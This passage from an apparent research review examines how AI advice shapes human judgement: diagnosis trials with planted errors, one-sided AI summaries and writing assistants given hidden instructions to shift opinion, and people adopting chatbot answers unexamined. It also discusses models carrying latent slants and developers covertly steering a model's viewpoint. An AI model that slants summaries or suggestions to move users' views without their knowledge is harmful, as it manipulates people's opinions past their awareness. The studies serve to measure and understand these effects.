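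Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ordinary reference sources and optional advice from GPT-4o. Half the physicians could consult unaltered advice. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. About 70 percent of the participants in each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians graded the answers, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each participant was in.

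The average score was 84.9 percent with the unaltered advice and 73.3 percent with the faulty advice. The raw difference is therefore 11.6 percentage points. The paper's main result, a reduction of 14.0 points, is an adjusted difference from a statistical model, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. For the first-choice diagnosis alone, accuracy was 90.5 and 76.1 percent, a raw difference of 14.4 points and an adjusted one of 18.3. (It is a coincidence that the adjusted figure for the first outcome is so close to the raw figure for the second.)

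These averages cover all six cases, but only three had errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the raw loss on the cases with errors was about 23 points. If the physicians who never consulted the advice lost nothing, the loss among those who did was about 33 points.

It is less clear how much of this is automation bias, because the comparison group had good advice on every case. As with the mammograms, the gap includes the loss of good advice as well as the harm from bad advice. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, as Sánchez points out, because everyone had taken it. But the loss of good advice seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, so 20 hours of training probably didn't make the physicians immune to automation bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later study by the same team, tested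 a behavioural nudge to reduce it.

In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the ordinary difficulty of judging advice when you aren't sure of the answer.

### Good advice that doesn't help

Doctors can also fail to benefit from AI that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to diagnose up to six difficult written cases using either ordinary resources, such as medical databases and Google, or those resources plus GPT-4. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so the model could not have seen them in training.

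Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is quite possible. The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, and its median score was 92 percent, 16 points above that of the physicians who had access to it.

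This looks like severe under-reliance, but there are at least two other explanations. First, the physicians never saw the answers that scored 92 percent. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds and submitted each case in full, while the physicians wrote their own prompts, and 14 of the 50 had used the chatbot at most once before. Some may have asked vague questions and received mediocre answers, rather than rejecting good advice. Second, most of the points were for listing plausible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, and the final diagnosis earned only two of 19. Language models write thorough lists without getting tired, so the 16-point gap between GPT-4 and the physicians without it may overstate how much better it was at diagnosis.

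A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues compared people and AI working together with each working alone. According to Medical Economics, combining the two improved results when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone.

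We would expect this pattern if people can't reliably tell when the AI is right. The woman in the earlier example scored 84 with an AI that would have scored 90 alone, because she too often overruled it when it was right. Medical Economics attributes the losses partly to algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate, which is strongest among highly trained experts. It also mentions loss of skill, for which the main evidence comes from colonoscopy.

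Beating the AI alone is a demanding standard, however. The woman would have scored 70 without help, so the AI still improved her result by 14 points. The 6 points lost by keeping her involved matter if a hospital could safely let the AI decide by itself, but if the law or good sense requires a doctor to decide, the 14-point gain is more relevant.

### Have newer trials changed the picture?

Newer trials have found clearer benefits. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 US physicians using the same cases and scoring method as Goh and colleagues. The researchers gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's, and list where the two agreed and disagreed. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent on average. Those who answered first and then saw the AI's analysis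 scored 82 percent, up from 75 percent for their initial answers. The AI alone scored between 87 and 90 percent, depending on the measure, and neither group scored significantly lower.

These physicians pasted the full case into the system, so nearly all of them got a good answer. That suggests the gap in the earlier trial came more from how physicians used the chatbot than from stubborn rejection of its advice. But Everett and colleagues had no group with an ordinary chatbot, and their participants had more experience with AI than those in the earlier trial, so their claim that the gains come from tailoring the system is plausible but unproven. The 75 percent baseline also comes from one group's initial answers rather than a separate control group, so some of that group's improvement could reflect a second look at the case.

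*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial in Pakistan, found a much larger benefit. Of the 58 physicians with AI training who completed the study, those with a language model scored 71.4 percent and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6 percent. The model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. The abstract concludes that AI education is critical, but both groups had received the training, so the trial shows the benefit of the model, not of the education. The physicians without the model also scored far lower than the US physicians in the other two trials, which left much more room for improvement.

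The trial with planted errors also tested trained physicians in Pakistan on six written cases, and they scored 73.3 percent even when half of the cases came with faulty advice. Compared with this result, that score would suggest that advice that is wrong half the time is far better than none. The two trials probably aren't comparable enough to support that conclusion, because the participants differed and the cases may have too. Still, harm from faulty advice in an experiment doesn't establish that doctors would be better off without the tool.

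*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an AI assistant in conditions closer to an ordinary appointment. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some of these, chosen at random, an assistant based on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it. The authors' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant. Doctors also could not look anything up in the consultations without it, which probably makes the benefit seem larger than it would be in practice.

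Unusually, the assistant also ran in the background when doctors couldn't see it, so the researchers could check how often doctors made the same mistake on their own. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8 percent of cases with the suggestion on screen and in 38.8 percent with it hidden. About 70 percent of the matches would therefore have occurred anyway. The 17-point difference suggests automation bias, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and 13 doctors are too few to show whether the effect is real.

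Three experiments give a rough count of how often AI advice helps and harms. Everett and colleagues found that, in the group that answered before seeing the AI's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 medical students rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 and worsened for 26. In the pathology experiment, where the system was substantially wrong on about half of the images, there were 29 improvements and 38 harmful switches. The accuracy of the advice probably explains much of this variation, though the three experiments measured different things.

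The students in both groups whose accuracy changed rated the AI as more influential than those whose accuracy stayed the same did. They seem to have noticed that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether it had made them more accurate.

Goh and colleagues found no clear benefit from giving doctors access to a language model, but in several later trials access improved their diagnoses. Doctors with AI still haven't outperformed AI alone in any trial that compared the two, and they remain vulnerable to its mistakes. The trials that name their model used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, both far behind the best systems of late 2026. With a more accurate model, following the advice would do less harm on average, while overruling it would do more. None of these trials tested how doctors handle the rarer mistakes of such a model.

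### Task, interface and accountability

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 describes automation bias as varying with the task, the design of the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The medical evidence is stronger for the effects of task and interface design than for the effect of accountability.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps most where its advice is easy to check. A radiologist can look at a marked spot in a second or two, while checking a fluently written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The suggestion fits the strong results from screening, but nobody has tested it directly. Everett and colleagues found that AI can also help with open-ended diagnosis, although Sánchez's review counts only the trial by Goh and colleagues as randomised evidence on that question.

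In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first, which complicates the usual advice to think first and consult the AI afterwards. One reason may be that the physicians' answers anchored the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48 percent of cases when the physician had gone first, and in only 3 percent when the AI had. This happened even though the researchers had told the model to disregard the physician's answers. A doctor who shares a hunch with the AI before asking for its opinion may just get the hunch back. Writing the hunch down without showing it to the AI would avoid this and still protect the doctor's independent view.

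Dratsch suggested two further remedies in a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that publishes *Radiology*: showing how probable each AI output is, and making sure that users feel accountable for their own decisions. Low scores reassured participants in the eye-tracking study, which gives the first idea some support. The second is harder to judge from these experiments, because no real patient's care depended on the participants' answers. Accountability could also make doctors either more or less likely to follow the AI. Sánchez notes that doctors may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, and for disregarding available information if they reject a correct one. A doctor who fears the second kind of liability more has a reason to follow the AI even when in doubt.

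## Framing and selection in AI summaries and suggested text

In the experiments with doctors, each case had a right diagnosis. Opinions about strikes or the death penalty can't be checked against a right answer, so an experiment can show that an AI output changed them, but not whether it made them better or worse.

### How accurate text moves opinion

Suppose a city closes a street to cars for a year and publishes a 60-page report on the results. Air pollution fell by a fifth and fewer cyclists got hurt, but shops took in 4 percent less and buses ran three minutes slower. A writer can summarise this in favour of the closure without writing anything false. She can leave out the shops (selection), give pollution three sentences and the buses half of one (emphasis), put the cyclists first (order), or write that takings "dipped" rather than that shops "lost business" (word choice). A language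 model that summarises the report also has to make these choices, even if nobody has decided how it should.

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested selection and order. They showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. About four-fifths of the participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The summary drew only on headlines and snippets already on the page.

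The summary changed people's opinions even though it added no information. On a six-point scale, people who saw a summary of the benefits were 0.38 points more favourable than those who saw no summary (d = 0.25), and people who saw a summary of the harms were 0.40 points less favourable (d = 0.27). The harm summaries also affected what people said they would do and which policies they supported, while the benefit summaries had no significant effect on either. A harm summary at the top of the page made attitudes 0.26 points less favourable than one in the middle did, but position made no significant difference for benefit summaries.

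Participants spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one. Since the summary added 100 words to read, they probably paid less attention to the twelve results, two-thirds of which would have balanced or diluted it. The summaries were faithful to the page, but some pages contained false information, and the researchers debriefed the participants who had seen it afterwards. Participants also couldn't click on any of the results, as they might have at home.

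Selection can also affect people considering an expensive purchase. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues describe a field experiment with 152,634 shoppers on an Asian car-sales website, where the average car cost about $62,000. Some shoppers saw summaries of customer reviews that listed strengths and weaknesses, and others saw summaries that listed only strengths. When the summaries had no label showing who wrote them, shoppers requested a dealer appointment for 2.70 percent of cars with a positive-only summary and 2.51 percent of cars with a balanced one. Purchases did not differ significantly (0.12 and 0.10 percent), perhaps because buyers had learned about the weaknesses by then.

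### Latent and prompted bias

Xu and colleagues studied prompted bias, a slant that somebody requests, by asking GPT-4o for one-sided summaries. Latent bias is a slant in a model's default output that the user did not ask for. It can come from the training data or later stages of training, and a developer can also introduce it deliberately by steering the model towards a viewpoint without telling users. Latent bias therefore produces influence without intent only when nobody put it there to change people's views.

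*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) compares the two biases in a preregistered experiment with 1,912 Americans. Everyone read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and the 1968 student protests of the Third World Liberation Front, which led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. The researchers randomly assigned each person either Wikipedia's version of both events or one of three versions by GPT-4o. For the default version, they told the model only that it was a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it a set of survey answers expressing that ideology. All the versions were factually accurate.

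After each text, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

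The differences come from unrounded averages. The default version moved opinion about half as far as the deliberately liberal one, but the evidence for this default effect is fairly weak. If the four groups were equal, each had about 478 people, well short of the 800 or so needed to detect a d of 0.14 reliably. With groups of that size, the true effect could plausibly lie between about 0.01 and 0.27.

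The results by ideology add to the doubt. The liberal version moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives. The default version had no significant effect on any of the three groups, and a further analysis found moderate evidence that it had none. Its overall effect is roughly an average of its effects on the three groups, so it can't be real if all three are zero. Either the default version did move some readers and the separate groups were too small to show it, or the overall result was partly due to chance.

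Wikipedia is also an imperfect baseline because it has its own slants and its style differs from GPT-4o's, so some of the 0.10 points could come from clearer writing rather than framing. Comparing the liberal and conservative versions avoids this problem, because the same model wrote both about the same events. Their readers ended up 0.31 points apart, which is good evidence that framing can move opinion even when the facts are right.

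It is unclear how far the default result generalises. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also tended to frame many similar events liberally, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, even without the instruction to act as a historian. They did not test how those summaries affected readers. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the framing in other models may be more liberal, less liberal or conservative.

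### Readers who learn more

AI summaries can also inform people very well. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports how well people remembered facts about the same two events. The participants were apparently the same, since both papers describe 1,912 people and the same four versions. Readers of the default AI summaries answered more factual questions correctly than readers of Wikipedia (d = 0.48), an effect more than three times as large as the default summaries' effect on opinion.

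An earlier experiment with 193 people compared a ChatGPT summary of the Seattle strike with a blog post by experts and found the same effect size (d = 0.48). That comparison favoured the AI, because the researchers had given ChatGPT the test questions and answers and told it to include the relevant information. In the larger experiment, they took the questions from facts that appeared in every version. The AI summaries had shorter sentences and scored better on standard readability measures, which may explain much of the advantage. People took the tests straight after reading, so the results don't show what they would remember a month later.

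Neither telling readers that an AI had written the text nor giving the text a political slant reduced the benefit. Readers of the conservative version tended to do slightly better than readers of the other two AI versions. The benefit also appeared across levels of income, education and digital literacy.

A summary can inform people well and also shift their opinions. If a publisher checked its AI summaries for factual errors and then tested how much readers had learned, it would conclude that the default version was better than Wikipedia's, but it would not detect a slant through either check.

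### How often ordinary summaries change the framing

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often language models' default summaries change the framing of a text. The overall sentiment changed in 26 percent of cases, and in 10 percent the summary gave extra weight to the earlier part of the source. A summary like that could underplay the evidence of the worker whose strongest support is an email on page 112.

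The 26 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, uses a language model to classify each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and breaks down the changes for four models. Nearly all were moves into or out of neutral. Among summaries of product reviews, only 1.4 to 2.2 percent went from negative to positive, depending on the model. The most common change was from positive to neutral, so the models were more likely to tone down praise than to add it.

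Some of these changes may be improvements. In one example, a reviewer praises a Samsung tablet's apps and speed, complains at length about its storage, and decides to return it. GPT-3.5's summary kept the main complaints and the return but dropped much of the praise, which moved the classification from neutral to negative. A shopper might reasonably prefer the summary, since the reviewer was sending the tablet back. The classifier can also make mistakes, which may look like changes in framing.

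Alessa and colleagues also tested whether such changes affect people's choices. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for those who read the originals. The researchers had picked examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, so the experiment shows how much a badly distorted summary can matter. The earlier breakdown suggests that such summaries are rare. Most of the models were small, and the best-known, GPT-3.5, was already old.

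For news, the evidence is more favourable. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) finds that the summaries tend to be less politically slanted than the articles. On abortion, 36 percent of right-leaning articles and 29 percent of left-leaning ones received more neutral summaries. But summaries of neutral articles sometimes introduced a slant. Among neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9 percent received a right-leaning summary and 1 percent a left-leaning one. Among those from left-leaning outlets, 6 percent received a left-leaning summary and almost none a right-leaning one. Among neutral articles about abortion, 10 percent received left-leaning summaries and 4 percent right-leaning ones. Someone who usually reads partisan news would probably get a more balanced picture from these summaries, but someone who reads neutral reporting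 might occasionally get a less balanced one.

A slant can also arise for reasons unrelated to a model's politics. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that AI summaries of Amazon reviews give too much weight to fake reviews. Summarisers pick out themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews resemble one another more than genuine ones do. Looking for common themes is a sensible way to summarise, and presumably nobody chose it to promote fake reviews.

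### Writing with suggestions

AI can influence people when they write as well as when they read. If an assistant keeps suggesting the next phrase, the writer may express a view she otherwise wouldn't have, and then come to hold it.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. When a writer paused, the assistant suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word.

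People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in a given sentence that it was good. They also seemed to change their minds somewhat. In a survey after the task, 45 percent of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19). Both effects were less than half the size of the effect on the writing itself (d of about 0.5).

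Participants' wish to save effort explains only part of the result. Those who finished in under 160 seconds were the most likely to repeat the assistant's view, but those who spent four to six minutes on the task still tended to favour it. On average, participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only about 12 percent in full from the assistant's suggestions.

Jakesch and colleagues call this influence "latent persuasion", although they produced the bias in their experiment with a hidden instruction to the model. In early trials, when a writer argued strongly against the assigned view, the model's suggestions began to support the writer's position. The researchers therefore inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to maintain the bias. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction, so it may reinforce what the writer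 already thinks more often than it shifts her views towards the model's own bias.

Four of the same researchers worked on a larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026). It reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both in detail. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and some read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing.

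Participants who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the influence comes partly from people working the AI's views into their own writing. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the act of writing, because a person can skim a list once and forget it, while suggestions keep appearing as she decides what to write next.

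The roughly 30 percent of participants who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted, which rehearsal alone can't easily explain. This group was self-selected, but in the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none probably started out further from the AI's position than average, which makes their shift more notable.

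Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author, mentions three possible mechanisms. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, which psychologists explain by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of being inconsistent. They may infer their opinions from their own words, as they might infer someone else's. Or the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards, which could also happen to people who read the suggestions and rejected them. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these mechanisms.

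### Why warnings failed

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4 gave some of them suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the example of a participant typing "In my view," and the assistant adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Only participants with an assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its position.

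The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others right after. Neither message reduced the shift, according to Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

The most likely reason is that people couldn't see the bias even when they knew to look for it. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. Jakesch and colleagues had similarly found that only 10 percent of participants noticed the assistant was one-sided when it agreed with their own view, and 30 percent when it disagreed. People who get a general warning have a reason to be cautious but still don't know which arguments are missing. Costello and colleagues reversed the effect of a misleading chatbot by correcting its specific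 false claims, but one-sided suggestions may contain no false claims to correct.

The warnings failed, but Williams-Ceci wonders whether one next to each biased suggestion would work better. Naaman writes down his thoughts before asking an AI for help, so that he knows the original idea was his.

In both writing studies, the researchers made the assistants strongly one-sided, and neither study measured how slanted ordinary assistants are. Suggested text could also influence people in beneficial ways. The University of Chicago's *Who Gets Hired, Paid, and Liked* describes a study of how AI writing tools can affect people's gender stereotypes through language, and suggests that the effects could spread through documents such as hiring memos and performance evaluations.

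### Small shifts and large audiences

The default summaries' effect on opinion is small even by the standards of psychology. Their d of 0.14 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups*, a study of stereotypes in language, cites a review that puts the typical published effect in psychology between 0.13 and 0.19. The true figure may be no more than 0.10, because journals prefer striking results. The study nevertheless argues that a small bias can have large consequences if an AI system repeats it in billions of interactions.

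If voters are evenly split on a ballot measure and their opinions follow a bell curve, shifting everyone's opinion by 0.14 standard deviations (d = 0.14) would put about 55.6 percent on the favoured side. If only one voter in ten reads a slanted summary, the favoured side's share rises by about 0.56 percentage points, or 28,000 votes out of 5 million, which could decide a close contest. Naaman told Science News that flipping an election takes only "20,000 people in Pennsylvania".

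This calculation probably overstates the danger. It assumes that opinions on a live political question move as easily as people's opinions did after they read about a strike in 1919. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the benefit summaries affected people who knew little about the topic more, and they changed attitudes without significantly changing intentions. The calculation also assumes that voters would otherwise have read something neutral. If a mildly slanted summary replaces a strongly slanted article, its readers may end up with a more balanced view. But the slants of many different newspapers partly cancel out across a population, while the slant of one widely used model does not.

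The arithmetic also depends on the shift lasting until people vote. Xu and colleagues asked for opinions soon after participants had read the texts, as did Shu and colleagues. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions weeks before the writing task, but afterwards measured only the short-term effect. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their experiment was "likely transient", though they added that people use real assistants repeatedly. Even a shift that fades within a week could persist if the same assistant renews it every day. People might also grow used to its suggestions and stop noticing them. To find out, researchers would need to follow regular users for months and compare them with people who had stopped using the assistant.

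## Taking the AI's answer as one's own: cognitive surrender and belief offloading

Someone who asks a chatbot a question can skip the thinking and hand in its reply, whereas people who write with an AI assistant still compose most of the sentences themselves. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) calls this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Belief offloading is a separate idea about what happens afterwards, when a view that came from an AI becomes part of how a person thinks and acts.

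### Tri-System Theory

Dual-process theory places both intuition and deliberation inside the head. Shaw and Nave think this account is out of date because people can now hand reasoning to a machine. They add a System 3, which is reasoning done by an AI system. Like System 0, it can prepare material for intuition and deliberation, but it can also replace both and supply the final answer.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to refinance her mortgage. She lists what matters to her, asks a chatbot to work out the new monthly payment, and weighs the saving against the fees. This is cognitive offloading, an older term for delegating one step of a task while keeping control of the rest. If she instead asks the chatbot whether to refinance, and applies because it replied yes, she has surrendered. In outline:

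offloading: question → own thinking → AI helps → own thinking → answer

surrender: question → brief intuition → AI → answer

The theory also includes an "autopilot" route, in which the person asks the AI before thinking about the question at all, and mixed routes such as checking an answer and then adopting it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses the distinction to explain why calculators and chatbots might affect maths students differently. A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the student to work out which sums to do, while a chatbot can do both.

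Cognitive surrender, unlike automation bias, isn't always a mistake, and Shaw and Nave call it "not inherently irrational". It is defined by how little the person examined the answer, which is hard to see from outside. Two women could read the same reply and both apply to refinance, even though only one of them checked the figures.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

The experiments used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has an answer that seems right but is wrong. *A New Wharton Study on AI Warns of a Growing Problem* (Romero, 2026) gives the classic example. A bat and a ball together cost £1.10, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p, but the answer that springs to mind is 10p, which would make the bat £1.10 and the pair £1.20. Shaw and Nave used reworded puzzles, which participants were less likely to recognise. Across the experiments,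 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers.

In the first experiment, 359 people attempted the puzzles in a university laboratory. A third worked alone. The others had a chat window with GPT-4o, which they could use or ignore. For each puzzle, hidden instructions randomly made the model give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation either way.

People who worked alone got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. Those with the chat window got 71.0 percent right when the AI's answer was correct and 31.5 percent when it was faulty. They opened the chat on just over half the puzzles. When they consulted the AI, they followed 92.7 percent of its correct answers and 79.8 percent of its faulty ones.

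The second experiment, with 485 people, gave about half of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone had the chat window except on one randomly chosen puzzle, which served as the unaided baseline. The countdown lowered accuracy on that puzzle from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. Participants with the countdown consulted the AI about as often as those without it, and followed its faulty answers at much the same rate (72.3 percent with the countdown, 74.6 percent without). The pathologists who estimated tumour cells, by contrast, had relied on AI more when they were hurried.

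Shaw and Nave's conclusion that a correct AI "buffers" the effect of time pressure is a little misleading. In their pooled analysis, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both when people had no AI and when they had a correct one. The correct AI did raise scores. When its advice was correct, people who used the chat at least twice got 71.3 percent of puzzles right under time pressure, far more than unhurried people managed alone.

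In the third experiment, with 450 people, about half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. When they consulted the AI, they still followed most of its faulty answers, but they rejected 42.3 percent of them, compared with 20.0 percent in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers (92.2 percent, compared with 87.6), so they were more discerning and not just more suspicious.

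Trust in AI strongly predicted who followed it. In the first experiment, people one standard deviation above the average in trust had about 3.5 times the odds of following a faulty answer. If a person with average trust follows four faulty answers for each one they reject, a person with this higher level of trust would follow about 14 for each one rejected. People who did better on a short intelligence test followed fewer faulty answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking opened the chat less often, but once they opened it, they weren't reliably better at rejecting bad advice. Participants rated their trust after solving the puzzles, so using the AI may have affected their ratings, as well as trust affecting how they used the AI.

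### How much harm the faulty advice did

In an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Shaw said that people adopted the AI's incorrect answers "over 80% of the time". This wording misleadingly suggests that faulty advice made four in five answers wrong.

For every 100 puzzles on which the AI would give a faulty answer, people with access to it consulted it on about 53 and copied its answer on about 42. They got 68.5 wrong, compared with 54.2 for people working alone, so the AI added a net 14.3 wrong answers. If it did harm only through copied answers, people would have got about 28 of those 42 wrong anyway.

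This was likely because the faulty advice gave the same wrong answers that people tend to give to these puzzles on their own. If someone already thinks the ball costs 10p and the chatbot also answers "10p", it has confirmed her mistake rather than replaced a better answer.

The 14.3-point figure includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat, so it understates the harm on those where they did. If the AI made no difference when the chat stayed closed, faulty advice lowered scores by about 27 points when people consulted it (14.3 / 0.528). By the same reasoning, correct advice raised scores by about 46 points (25.2 / 0.544).

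### The break-even point

Correct advice raised accuracy by 25.2 points over the unaided baseline, and faulty advice lowered it by 14.3. If the AI is right a share p of the time, the average effect of having access to it is:

change in accuracy = 25.2 × p − 14.3 × (1 − p)

The net effect of access on accuracy is zero when p is 14.3 / 39.5, or about 0.36. If the two effects stayed the same at other error rates, access would raise accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 36 percent of the time. In the experiment it was right about half the time, and access raised accuracy from 45.8 percent to about 51 percent. On the same assumption, an AI that was right 90 percent of the time would raise it to about 67 percent.

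People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. If participants had copied the AI on puzzles picked at random, using it would have improved their results only when its accuracy was above 45.8 percent. The actual threshold was lower, so participants seem to have used some judgement about when to ask the AI or when to believe it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had stopped thinking.

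The break-even point depends heavily on how well people do by themselves, as the third experiment suggests:

| | Alone | AI correct | AI faulty | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

Incentives and feedback made people better at rejecting bad advice, but they also made the AI less useful. With them, people solved far more puzzles alone, so they had more to lose from faulty advice and less to gain from correct advice. An AI that was right half the time didn't help them on average, since they got 63.3 percent right with it and 64.2 percent without. The unaided figures in this experiment come from one puzzle per person, so the 53 percent could easily be off by ten points or more.

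These figures may not hold for a much more accurate AI. People would probably consult it more and check it less, so each remaining mistake would do more damage.

### More confident than accurate

Access to the AI also made people more confident. In the first experiment, their average confidence in their answers was 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people who worked alone. Part of this increase was justified, because accuracy rose too, by about 5.5 points. But the gap between confidence and accuracy widened from about 20 points to about 26, and confidence wasn't significantly lower among people who happened to get more faulty answers from the AI. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after each puzzle, people were about as confident when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

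A later study found a much larger effect. For *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. When nothing was at stake, people without AI got 27.5 percent of the questions right and people with it got 9.2 percent. Yet in the one experiment that measured confidence, it was higher with AI, at 75.9 out of 100 compared with 29.6 without it.

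People with AI were also much less likely to admit they didn't know an answer. In the first experiment, they declined to answer 6 percent of the questions, compared with 36 percent for people without AI. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared on screen even if no one asked for it, the share fell from 35 percent to 1 percent.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Three stronger models the researchers tried were often right on five of the six questions, so people used to a good chatbot had some reason to expect a correct answer. Participants also lost nothing by guessing in these conditions. In other conditions, they earned 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 for a wrong one, so answering paid only if they had a better than even chance of being right. With those incentives,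 participants with AI asked for its advice a little less often and got more answers right, but they still declined to answer only 2 to 8 percent of the questions.

The loss of correct answers is harder to dismiss. People lost about two-thirds of the answers they would have got right when they had access to AI, but less than a third when they were given faulty advice on the puzzles. One reason may be that people can catch a wrong answer to a puzzle by doing the arithmetic, whereas someone who only half remembers a film has nothing to check the AI against.

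### A third system, or ordinary trust?

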